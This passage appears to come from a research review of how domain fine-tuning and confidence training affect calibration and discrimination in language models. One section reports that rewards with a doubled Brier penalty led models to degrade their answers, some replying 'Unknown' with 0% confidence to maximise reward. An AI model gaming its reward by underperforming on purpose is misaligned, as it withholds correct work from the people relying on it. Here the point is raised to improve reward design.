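The medical variant got about 36 fewer questions right. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.027, so a difference this large is unlikely to arise by chance alone. If the models had answered two separate sets of 1,552 questions, the same difference would have had a *p*-value of about 0.14, which is inconclusive.

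MedGemma's ECE was lower almost entirely because it was less overconfident. Its confidence fell by 4.7 points and its accuracy by 2.3, which reduced its overconfidence by 2.4 points. Its AUROC hardly changed, so medical training had lowered its confidence without making it better at recognising its errors.

The change in confidence is larger on the log-odds scale. Gemma's mean confidence corresponds to odds of 82 to 1, and MedGemma's to 16 to 1. Both models were still far too confident, since the actual odds of a right answer were 3.1 to 1 for Gemma and 2.8 to 1 for MedGemma.

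MedGemma's lower confidence had no benefit on this exam. A right answer earns three points, a wrong one loses one point and a blank scores zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. Even the least confident tenth of MedGemma's answers were right 37% of the time, so abstaining would not have helped. The model's drop in accuracy lowered its net score (right answers minus a third of the wrong ones) by about 3 points per 100 questions.

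MedGemma doesn't seem to have an advantage in particular specialties either. It was less accurate than Gemma in 13 of the 18 specialties with enough labelled questions, and it led in only three, by at most 7 points. These comparisons are rough because some specialties had as few as ten questions. The study also used a single Spanish prompt, which may have suited one model better than the other. It didn't analyse stated confidence for this comparison.

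### An exam from after the models' release

The exams from 2018 to 2024 were public before the models were released, so the models may have seen the questions and answers in training, a problem called *contamination*. Contamination can raise a model's accuracy and confidence without any medical knowledge. It could also distort the comparison between variants. If medical training overwrote some answers that Gemma had memorised, MedGemma would score lower on old exams without knowing less medicine.

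As a control, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues analysed the 2025 exam separately. Candidates sat it on 24 January 2026, after the release of all the models. The table shows MedGemma's results minus Gemma's:

| | 2018–2024 exams (1,358 questions) | 2025 exam (194 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −2.7 points | +1.0 point |
| Mean confidence | −4.6 points | −4.9 points |
| ECE | −0.020 | −0.059 |
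| AUROC | +0.006 | −0.042 |

The fall in confidence was almost the same on the new exam, so memorisation doesn't explain it. The loss of accuracy didn't reappear, but 194 questions are too few to rule it out. The 95% interval for the accuracy difference on the new exam runs from −4.1 to +5.7 points, which includes the earlier result.

Two other findings suggest that memorisation had little effect. Both models were slightly more accurate on the new 2025 exam than on the old ones. Gemma's lead was no smaller on the 2024 exam (4.0 points) than on the 2018–2023 exams (2.5 points), although the 2024 questions had been public for less time. But the 2025 exam may have been easier, which would hide the effect of losing memorised answers, and one new exam isn't enough to settle whether memorisation mattered.

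### UltraMedical and medical jargon

Medical training seems to have raised confidence in another pair of models. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the medical variant Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical on terms from anonymised patient records. In one task, the models chose the definition of a term in context from five options. In the other, they decided whether the term was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. Half of the terms in this task counted as jargon.

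| Task | Questions | Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a definition | 1,495 | 76.1% right | 74.1% right |
| Identifying jargon | 2,990 | 58.8% right | 53.1% right |

Instruct stayed ahead under every rewording of the prompts. However, its lead on definitions shrank to 0.3 points when the prompt no longer told the model it was a clinical assistant, so the difference on that task may be negligible.

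Keng and Sun also plotted accuracy against confidence, which they calculated from the scores for the answer letters. On both tasks, Instruct was closer to perfect calibration. UltraMedical's accuracy was consistently lower in the high-confidence bins, the usual sign of overconfidence.

Where the two models disagreed on the jargon task, they made mostly opposite kinds of error. UltraMedical was wrong on 368 terms that Instruct got right, and in 367 of these it called an ordinary word, such as "elevated", jargon. Instruct was wrong on 197 terms that UltraMedical got right, and in 196 of these it missed a specialised meaning, such as "dressings" for wound coverings. McNemar's test shows that the difference between 368 and 197 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The accuracy figures imply that both models were wrong on about 1,035 other terms.

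### Overconfidence or a lower threshold for "jargon"?

UltraMedical's errors could come from a lower threshold for calling a term jargon rather than from a general tendency to be too sure. A lower threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Based on the counts, UltraMedical's hit rate was 13 percentage points higher than Instruct's, and its false-alarm rate was 24 points higher.

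Keng and Sun say that Instruct's errors were divided roughly equally between false positives and false negatives. If the division was exactly equal, the signal detection formulas give these estimates:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 59% | 41% | 0.44 | 0 |
| UltraMedical | 72% | 66% | 0.17 | −0.49 |

On these figures, UltraMedical needed much less evidence to call a word jargon, but it was also worse at distinguishing jargon from ordinary words. A lower threshold for calling a word jargon therefore explains only part of the result.

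Keng and Sun also compared confidence margins, meaning the gap between a model's raw scores for its two possible answers. On the terms where the models disagreed, the average margin was 1.64 for Instruct (equivalent to a probability of about 84%) and 3.04 for UltraMedical (about 95%). UltraMedical's larger margin may reflect overconfidence, but a bias towards "jargon" would also produce it, because adding a constant to the score for "jargon" increases the margin whenever the model wrongly gives that answer.

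The definition task is better evidence of overconfidence because its correct answers were spread evenly over the five letters and a tendency to call words jargon doesn't affect the results. UltraMedical was still more overconfident than Instruct on this task, although its accuracy was only 2 points lower. At least some of the change therefore seems to be real overconfidence about medical terms.

To find out what had changed inside the model, Keng and Sun split its final scores into contributions from 1,056 components. Of these, 1,024 are attention heads, which carry information between words, and 32 are blocks that process each position separately:

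score of an answer = Σ weight(j) × contribution of component *j* to that answer

The components that were most accurate on their own ranked similarly in the two models, especially on the definition task. Keng and Sun then trained only the weights, which are normally all 1, using 1,200 terms. UltraMedical's accuracy on the jargon task rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, while Instruct's fell from 58.8% to 57.8%.

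In UltraMedical, this training reduced the weights of two components that strongly favoured "jargon" almost to zero. Keng and Sun report that it corrected 270 false positives and added 146 false negatives. Those counts would raise accuracy by 4.1 points rather than 3.0, so they can't include every answer that changed. Keng and Sun conclude that medical training had amplified an existing tendency instead of reorganising the model's knowledge. This supports the threshold explanation, but the new weights closed only about half of the gap between the models. The method also captures only each component's direct effect on the answer, not its influence on later components.

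The labels are also open to question, and some of UltraMedical's 367 "errors" may be defensible. All the terms, including those labeled ordinary, came from a collection in which experts had marked words as difficult for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun reclassified a term as ordinary if its medical definition closely resembled a non-technical one in Wiktionary. When UltraMedical called one of these terms jargon, its answer matched the experts' original label.

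Testing UltraMedical on jargon from another field could show whether the threshold had shifted for technical words in general or only for medical ones. Keng and Sun built a suitable test from materials science abstracts, but they report results only for Instruct, which got 73.9% right. They found nine components that were among the 50 most accurate on both medical and materials jargon, but not on a general yes-or-no reading task. Instruct's ability to recognize technical vocabulary therefore seems partly general, so medical training could have affected it in every field.

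### Why the two results differ

MedGemma was less overconfident than its general-purpose version and UltraMedical was more overconfident than its own, but the studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The developers used different training data and methods. The tasks also differed, since answering exam questions requires more than recognising and defining terms. Both studies measured confidence using the model's scores for the answer options, but one averaged the highest probability among the four options, while the other relied mainly on calibration plots and margins.

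The models' starting points may matter as much. Gemma's mean confidence was already 98.8%, so it had almost no room to rise. The general Llama model was better calibrated and had more room to get worse. Further training could have shifted both models' confidence even if medical content had no consistent effect on it.

Neither study found that medical training improved knowledge, as measured by accuracy, or self-monitoring. MedGemma's AUROC was unchanged, and Keng and Sun didn't measure discrimination. The results therefore don't show what happens to confidence when a variant learns its subject, as in the two-by-two example. Steyvers and colleagues used a different intervention, training aimed at confidence itself.

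Both studies also measured the two variants' confidence only in medicine, so they lack the other half of the crossed design. Giving both Gemma models a law exam would help show whether MedGemma had become more cautious in general.

### Tests outside the tuned subject

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the biographies of 200 invented authors, which raised its accuracy on questions about them from 53.5% to 83.5%. They then asked the model to state its confidence on TruthfulQA, a separate set of questions about popular misconceptions. Its accuracy there fell by 13.9 points, and its Brier score worsened by 14.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

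Lost accuracy could explain most of that. If a model is always 95% confident, getting 13.9 fewer answers right per 100 worsens its Brier score by 12.5 points. But Prashant and colleagues also tried a method that takes smaller training steps when the model's error on the current examples is large. With this method, the model learned the biographies almost equally well (83.3%) and lost only 2.6 points of TruthfulQA accuracy, yet its Brier score still worsened by 9.1 points. Lost accuracy would account for only 2.6 of those points even if the model were always 100% confident.

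Training on one subject therefore changed either the model's confidence about another or how well that confidence matched the correctness of its answers. This is some of the clearest evidence that learning new facts can affect confidence beyond the subject learned. But the Brier score doesn't show whether confidence rose or fell, and there is no measurement of confidence about the biographies for comparison.

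Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, studied abstention by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either medical exam questions or general questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Both kinds of training made the model worse at declining unanswerable questions from other sources, such as questions with a false premise.

To check whether the HotpotQA-trained model could still recognise unanswerable questions, Shi and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, on the original model. The probe still separated answerable from unanswerable questions when they applied it unchanged to the HotpotQA-trained model. They conclude that fine-tuning damages how a model expresses its knowledge of its limits but leaves that knowledge intact.

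This would be a change in disposition, but the evidence has gaps. A probe can find information that the model never uses in its answers, and a model that recognises a false premise may not recognise its own error. The medical training may also have failed. The trained model got only 10.3% of the medical questions right, whereas guessing among four options would give 25%. Either the test left out the options or something went wrong in the training or scoring.

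The study closest to a crossed design examines reasoning training instead of medical training. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. They tested both pairs on general questions and on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. They made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by removing necessary information.

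On questions they should have declined to answer, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average, with drops in both groups of subjects. Reasoning training improved accuracy on answerable mathematics and science questions, so the drop in abstention in those subjects doesn't reflect a loss of ability. A general change in disposition is a better explanation. The models' written reasoning also contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, which suggests that they often detected a problem but answered anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions and likewise attributes poorer abstention to reasoning training.

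However, these results concern abstention, not calibration, and many of the questions lacked information rather than testing the limits of the model's knowledge. The small model that judged whether each reply was an abstention was right on only 88% of the replies people checked.

For programming, *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) has almost the right design. It compared base models with variants trained on one programming language or on eight, and tested them on eight languages. It reports that the correlation between performance and "overestimation" rose from 0.775 for the base models to 0.921 after training on one language. But overestimation here is the difference between two confidence scores, one from rating each question and one from comparing pairs of questions, so it doesn't involve accuracy. The study also combines trained and untrained languages in a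 single figure, so readers can't compare the two, which is the most important comparison.

The legal and financial comparisons measured only performance. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that specialist legal models built on older bases did relatively poorly overall. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a financial variant of Qwen2.5-7B was better than its base at finding errors in financial documents, but its overall score of 15.8% was far below the 40.0% scored by Qwen3-8B, a newer general model. The financial variant and its base would be good candidates for a calibration test because the variant improved at a task in its field.

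## Training experiments that test whether confidence carries over between domains

Disposition is hard to test with specialist models because training in a subject can change both a model's knowledge and its confidence. Other experiments try to change only the confidence. Researchers train a model on questions from one domain to state its confidence more accurately, then measure its confidence in a second domain where the training added no knowledge. If practice with arithmetic also makes the model's confidence about law more accurate, the training must have changed something that both domains share; otherwise, the model learned something specific to arithmetic.

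Early results were mixed. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues had promising results training a model to predict whether its answers were right, but found it hard to extend the skill to new kinds of question. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its uncertainty about mathematics, and it stayed reasonably well calibrated when the questions changed.

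Three things can carry over: the format for writing a confidence score, a habit of giving lower scores, and an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Only the last is better self-knowledge. But a habit of giving lower scores in every domain is still a change in disposition, so it is also evidence about whether overconfidence is general.

### From trivia and arithmetic to medicine and law

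Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on three sets of questions: arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, general trivia from TriviaQA, and difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 academic fields from MMLU-Pro. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many matched. The target confidence was the model's actual accuracy at that level of agreement, plus a little random noise. In MMLU-Pro, for example, eight matching answers out of ten might mean only a 35% chance of being right. The training examples contained the model's own most common answer, right or wrong, so they taught it no new facts.

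Before training, both models reported high confidence on every question set. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy ranged from 21% to 81% across the three training subjects and three further test sets. Its confidence scores clustered around 85%, 90% and 95%, so nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence. Adding that error to its accuracy therefore gives a rough estimate of its mean confidence, which was between 90% and 96% on all six sets. The same estimate for Llama was between 88% and 96%. That confidence changed so little while accuracy varied this much is good evidence of a general disposition.

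The table shows what happened on the three further test sets after training on all three subjects together:

| Test set | Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 69% → 68% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 | 62% → 62% |
| Law (LegalBench) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 58% → 62% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 56% → 52% |
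| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 81% → 78% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 80% → 82% |

AUROC rose in all six cases, and accuracy changed by at most 4 points. ECE fell in medicine and law but roughly doubled on TruthfulQA.

Lower scores would explain that pattern in ECE. Steyvers and colleagues removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, so the training questions were hard for the models and most targets were low. A model that learns to give lower scores from these questions will improve most where it was most overconfident, and may get worse where it was already close to calibrated, as on TruthfulQA. But uniformly lower scores can't explain the rise in AUROC.

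Medicine and law weren't entirely new to the trained models, since MMLU-Pro includes questions on both health and law. Training on one subject at a time gives a cleaner test. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini:

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Academic fields | 0.61 → 0.08 | 0.52 → 0.62 | 30% → 26% |
| Arithmetic | Trivia | 0.41 → 0.10 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 49% → 51% |
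| Academic fields | Arithmetic | 0.75 → 0.16 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 21% → 19% |
| Academic fields | Trivia | 0.41 → 0.04 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 49% → 49% |
| Trivia | Academic fields | 0.61 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 30% → 26% |
| Trivia | Arithmetic | 0.75 → 0.38 | 0.53 → 0.63 | 21% → 6% |

When results are weighted by the number of test questions, training in a different subject cut ECE by 0.45, compared with 0.57 for training in the same subject. It raised AUROC by 0.06, compared with 0.17. So more than three-quarters of the improvement in calibration carried over, but only about a third of the improvement in discrimination. For Llama, the shares were about half for calibration and about a quarter for discrimination.

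How sure these models sound therefore seems mostly general, while their ability to pick out their own errors seems to depend more on the subject. The second row shows the contrast best, because GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error on trivia fell by three-quarters after practice with arithmetic, but its confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The better AUROC in the first row may come partly from the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro.

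The change in AUROC in the last row doesn't isolate a change in confidence. Training on trivia also cut arithmetic accuracy from 21% to 6%, so the model was no longer giving the same answers.

### Rating one answer and comparing two

If training improves a model's general sense of what it knows, the improvement should also appear when the model expresses that sense in another way. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with a second task, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The task requires no confidence score, so a habit of giving high or low scores can't affect the result.

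Training GPT-4.1-mini to compare its confidence across questions also improved its comparisons in new subjects. On medicine, law and misconceptions, its choices agreed better with how consistently it answered each question, and the AUROC for this agreement rose by 0.07. But training on one task didn't improve the other. Training on comparisons left the ECE of its single-answer ratings unchanged and lowered their AUROC by about 0.02, and training on single-answer ratings also lowered the AUROC of its comparisons by about 0.02.

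Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. Training on comparing questions included no confidence scores, so it's not surprising that it didn't improve ECE. The lack of any gain in AUROC is stronger evidence, because a model that had become better at detecting its own errors should have ordered its scores better, even if they were all too high.

Training on ratings and comparisons together worked better than training on ratings alone. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.63 to 0.66 in law, and its ECE fell to 0.15 in both domains. Llama's single ratings improved too, but it did worse on comparisons than when it was trained on comparisons alone (0.66 against 0.69). Whether the two tasks come to share a mechanism may therefore depend on the model.

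### Checking what the model has learned

The main objection to these experiments is that the model may have learned only to use a new format or to give lower scores on average. Lower scores alone can make an overconfident model look much better calibrated. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) shows that adjusting the scores can improve calibration on other questions without any training of the model. It fitted formulas that convert raw confidence into better-calibrated scores on one set of mathematics questions, then applied them to another. Formulas fitted on the ordinary GSM8K problems improved calibration on a harder version, but those fitted on the harder version generally worsened it on the ordinary problems. A correction for hard questions probably lowers confidence too much for easy ones.

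Discrimination is the first thing to check. Steyvers and colleagues showed that training can change calibration and discrimination separately. When they trained models on the raw agreement among the ten answers instead of converting it into accuracy, AUROC was almost the same but ECE was 0.27 higher. These models gave lower confidence to answers that were more likely to be wrong, but they were still overconfident overall.

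A finer confidence scale could also raise AUROC a little by breaking ties between answers, but this doesn't seem to have mattered much here. On trivia, GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different confidence values after training with noise in the targets and only 12 after training without it. Across the three training subjects, AUROC was 0.76 with noise and 0.77 without.

Another control is to shuffle the confidence targets. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 2,000 trivia questions. Each question's target ranged from 5% to 95%, depending on how many of ten sampled answers were right. A control model was trained on the same questions and answers, but with the targets randomly reassigned among the questions. It could learn the format and the average score, but not which answers were less likely to be right.

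On new trivia questions, AUROC was 0.554 before training, 0.774 after training on the real targets and 0.501 after training on the shuffled ones, so the gain depended on the link between each question and its target. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) used the same control in a study of whether confidence training makes reasoning more efficient, and shuffling largely removed or reversed the gains.

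But Cacioli's model didn't become well calibrated. It gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and those answers were right 22% and 77% of the time, respectively. Its average confidence was within a percentage point of its accuracy, but its ECE was about 0.18. The result also came from a second attempt. The original, preregistered plan left out questions whose most common answer was wrong, so almost all the remaining targets were high, and AUROC fell to 0.509.

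The evidence that this training carried over to other subjects is weaker. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, AUROC was 0.535 before training, 0.616 after training on real targets and 0.523 after training on shuffled ones. But accuracy also rose from 54% to 77% with the real targets. Trivia practice is unlikely to have added that much academic knowledge. A more likely cause is a change in how the model wrote its answers or in how the scoring program read them. The program could read only 66 of the control model's 498 replies. Because AUROC tends to rise with accuracy, some of the apparent transfer may be unrelated to confidence.

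This is why accuracy also needs to stay constant. A convincing transfer experiment would show higher AUROC in the new domain, no such gain with shuffled targets, and unchanged answers. Steyvers and colleagues mostly showed the first and last, but they didn't train a model on shuffled targets.

### How the reward affects transfer

The experiments described so far trained models to imitate examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own outputs, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers can therefore keep the questions the same and change only what they reward.

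In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a similar dataset, then tested it on GSM8K arithmetic. The model produced its answers in a separate step before rating them, so the confidence training couldn't change the answers. This separation is a stronger safeguard than checking afterwards that accuracy stayed about the same.

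Jenane and colleagues compared two rewards. The Brier reward is one minus the Brier score of each answer, so for stated confidence *c* it is 1 − (1 − c)² after a right answer and 1 − c² after a wrong one. The other reward depends on how much the model's sampled answers to a question differ in meaning. They measured that variation as entropy and converted it into a probability of error with a formula fitted to trivia questions. The closer the model's stated uncertainty was to that probability, the higher the reward.

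| | ECE on trivia | AUROC on trivia | ECE on arithmetic | AUROC on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.0% | 0.52 | 32.2% | 0.54 |
| Untrained, asked to reason first | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Entropy-based reward | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

On arithmetic, ECE fell from 32% to 3% with the entropy-based reward but barely changed with the Brier reward, at 33%. AUROC was almost identical for the two rewards, so the choice of reward affected whether the improvement in calibration carried over but had little effect on discrimination.

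The improvement in discrimination carried over much less than it first appears to in the table. Both trained models reasoned about each answer before rating it, so the fair comparison is with the untrained model that did the same. Against that baseline, the entropy-based reward raised AUROC by 0.15 on trivia and by 0.05 on arithmetic, so about a third of the gain carried over, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

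The Brier reward's failure isn't a flaw in its incentives. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. But this only makes honest confidence the best policy on the questions used in training. A model that has learned the right scores for trivia gets no correction when it gives the wrong ones for arithmetic.

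The 3% error may also be partly luck, since it is lower than the error on trivia, which the model trained on. If the confidence it learned from trivia happened to match its accuracy in arithmetic, the same training could leave a much larger error on law. The experiment tested only one model on one new subject, so it can't show whether this happened.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found a similar difference when it trained models on mathematics and tested them on programming, and vice versa. One method it tested, RLCR, combines a reward for right answers with a Brier penalty. On programming tests, RLCR matched the study's own method on ECE after training on programming, but not after training on mathematics. The study's own method, which doesn't rely on the model writing its confidence in words, kept its advantage in the new domain.

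*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests a reason. During RLCR training, stated confidence stayed concentrated on a few high values. Eight attempts at a question produced fewer than 5.3 different confidence scores on average, so wrong answers rarely received a low score that the reward could reinforce. The models reduced their total penalty without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. An average confidence that suits the training questions won't necessarily suit another subject.

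A badly designed reward can even improve calibration by making a model answer worse. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, analysed rewards for answering and stating confidence at the same time. With one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty, the best expected reward is p², so a better answer always pays. Doubling the penalty changes this to

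2p² − p

which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect −0.12 at best. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it gets zero.

Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with several rewards on a version of HotpotQA that had some of the source passages removed. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21.0% when the reward was only for correct answers, 20.3% with a single Brier penalty and 9.6% with a double one. Some models trained on such rewards replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Checking only calibration would have missed the lost accuracy.

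### Similar and distant subjects

Transfer also depends on how different the subjects are. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) trained a probe of a model's internal activations on trivia, and the probe worked almost as well on other factual questions, including science. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to transfer confidence estimates based on internal activations between factual recall, logic and mathematics, with highly inconsistent results. Transfer worked better between datasets that needed similar reasoning.

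Both results fit a mechanism shared among similar tasks but not all tasks. They are weaker evidence about how sure a model sounds, which may not depend on what a probe detects. A probe might also fail in a new subject because it learned the wrong features in the old one, even if the model has a general signal elsewhere.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate "companion" to estimate a model's confidence in mathematics, and the companion also worked on factual questions. It outperformed a companion trained only after the model had finished learning, by a larger margin on factual questions than in mathematics. The reason may be that its training used answers from several stages of the model's development.

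Transfer may also work in only one direction. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on HotpotQA improved confidence on medical cases, but training on medical cases didn't improve confidence on HotpotQA. Reinforcement learning generally improved confidence in new subjects without significantly improving accuracy. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), a method that outperformed others after training on trivia or *Jeopardy!* questions lost that advantage on biomedical ones. A single failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that confidence in general is domain-specific. Researchers would need to test both directions and several pairs of subjects.

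### Training on known and new facts

Most fine-tuning aims to teach a subject or a task and changes confidence as a side effect. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that the effect depends on whether the model already knows the facts in its training data. They tested Llama-3-8B repeatedly on science questions from OpenBookQA and sorted them into known and unknown. They then trained versions of the model on six mixtures of equal size, ranging from all unknown questions to all known ones.

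The more known facts the training data contained, the worse the model's calibration became. The same happened on a set of science questions and a set of mathematics problems that the model hadn't trained on. Replacing only a fifth of the unknown facts with known ones made calibration worse. Three other models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, showed the same pattern.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to accuracy and confidence rising at different speeds. Standard training minimises −ln(p), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose the model already gives the correct answer a probability of 60%. The loss is 0.51, and raising the probability to 95% would cut it to 0.05. Training therefore keeps raising confidence, even though accuracy can't improve because the answer is already correct. If the model starts with the wrong answer, raising the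 probability of the correct one eventually changes the answer, and accuracy and confidence rise together.

The measurements fit this account. When the model was trained on known facts, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising until even wrong answers had an average confidence above 85%. When it was trained on unknown facts, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, AUROC was 0.85 for the model trained on unknown facts and 0.77 for the one trained on known facts, so the first model was not only less confident on average but also better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

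This finding can be reconciled with older advice against fine-tuning on new facts. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that new knowledge in fine-tuning data can trigger hallucinations. But a model can make more errors and still be better calibrated if its confidence falls by enough. A developer may therefore have to choose between protecting a model's existing knowledge and keeping its confidence in line with its accuracy.

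One response is to avoid training a model on facts it already knows. Somers and Kim (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models for Uncertainty Quantification*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU and updated its weights only when it didn't know an answer well enough. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more overconfident than the base model, whereas these conditional updates made it more underconfident. The conditional updates also spread its confidence scores more evenly, which makes them easier to correct afterwards. This supports Wang and colleagues' account, but the study tested one very small model on the same benchmark it was trained on, so it can't show whether the change carries over to other subjects.

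When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the known facts from two training sets, calibration improved on one and got worse on the other. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have a consistent effect either. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared confidence scores before and after fine-tuning in 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure. The scores got worse in 112 combinations and better in 104. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues reported in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (2025) that methods that insert facts without retraining can lower confidence too much.

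Wang and colleagues' remedy, CogCalib, keeps all the training data but changes the loss for facts the model already knows. It classes a fact as known if the model's loss on the correct answer is below a threshold, which it updates during training. For those facts, it adds a term to the loss that discourages extreme confidence. In one version, the term penalises distributions that put nearly all the probability on one answer. Unknown facts keep the ordinary loss, so the model can still learn them.

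One of their tests is close to the medicine-and-law comparison needed to separate knowledge from disposition. They trained Llama-3-8B on medical exam questions, with and without this penalty, and tested both versions on other subjects:

| Test subject | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, CogCalib | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 16.5% | 9.4% | 59.2% | 60.5% |
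| Law | 22.6% | 17.0% | 48.2% | 48.7% |
| Economics | 14.1% | 7.8% | 59.2% | 60.5% |
| Physics | 18.1% | 13.4% | 51.7% | 51.7% |

Although the penalty applied only to medical facts, ECE fell by 5.6 points in law and 7.1 in health, with little change in accuracy. This suggests a general change in the model's confidence. But the penalty lowers confidence by design, and there are no AUROC figures for this test, so the model's confidence may not distinguish correct answers from errors any better than before.

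A lower level of confidence doesn't automatically carry over either. Wang and colleagues also tried *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number to make its confidence more or less extreme. They chose the number using written answers to medical questions and applied it to the multiple-choice tests. ECE rose to 36.8% in health and 34.2% in law, much higher than without the correction. Since the correction failed even in health, the change from written answers to multiple choice is a more likely cause than the change of subject.

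## Studies of many models across many domains

Before training, the two models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments expressed about 90% confidence on questions from arithmetic to law. Two models are too few to show how common this is, or whether some models' confidence is accurate in medicine and others' in law. Three projects from 2026 each tested at least 20 models in several domains, which comes much closer to a crossed design, where every model is tested in every domain. In one, models gave a confidence score with each answer; in another, they could keep or withdraw their answers; and in the third, they said beforehand whether they could answer.

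### The Metacognitive Profile Atlas

*Metacognition* is psychologists' term for monitoring one's own thinking. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 250 in each of six groups of subjects. The models answered each question in a separate conversation, giving a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The main metric was AUROC, so the Atlas measures discrimination, not the level of confidence.

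| Group | Mean AUROC | Models that did best here | Models that did worst here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

When Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times, the applied group ranked first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science each ranked in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. The order of the middle groups is uncertain. After correction for 15 comparisons, the applied group was significantly better than every group except factual recall, and no other difference was significant.

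Differences in knowledge don't easily explain this result. AUROC tends to rise with accuracy, but the models were least accurate on the applied questions (83%) and most accurate on the humanities ones (92%). Cacioli suggests that applied questions often depend on a specific fact, and that having or lacking a fact may leave a clear internal trace. On a formal problem, a model can take a series of plausible steps and still reach a wrong answer. The Atlas didn't examine the models' internal activations, so this is only a hypothesis.

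The groups are also questionable. Models' scores for judging themselves were no more alike on two subjects from the same group than on two subjects from different groups, and the average correlation was 0.17 in both cases. When Cacioli ranked 47 subjects individually, the applied ones didn't rank significantly higher than the formal and scientific ones. The ordering therefore describes these collections of questions better than it describes kinds of knowledge. It also doesn't help compare medicine with law, because both are in the applied group.

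### Stable averages, unstable profiles

In the effects model, the differences between the six groups are domain effects, and a model's overall AUROC reflects its model effect. The interactions make up a model's *profile*, the groups in which it judges itself unusually well or badly. A profile is useful only if it would look similar on other questions. Rahnev (2025) calls this precision, meaning that repeated measurements of something that hasn't changed should give similar results.

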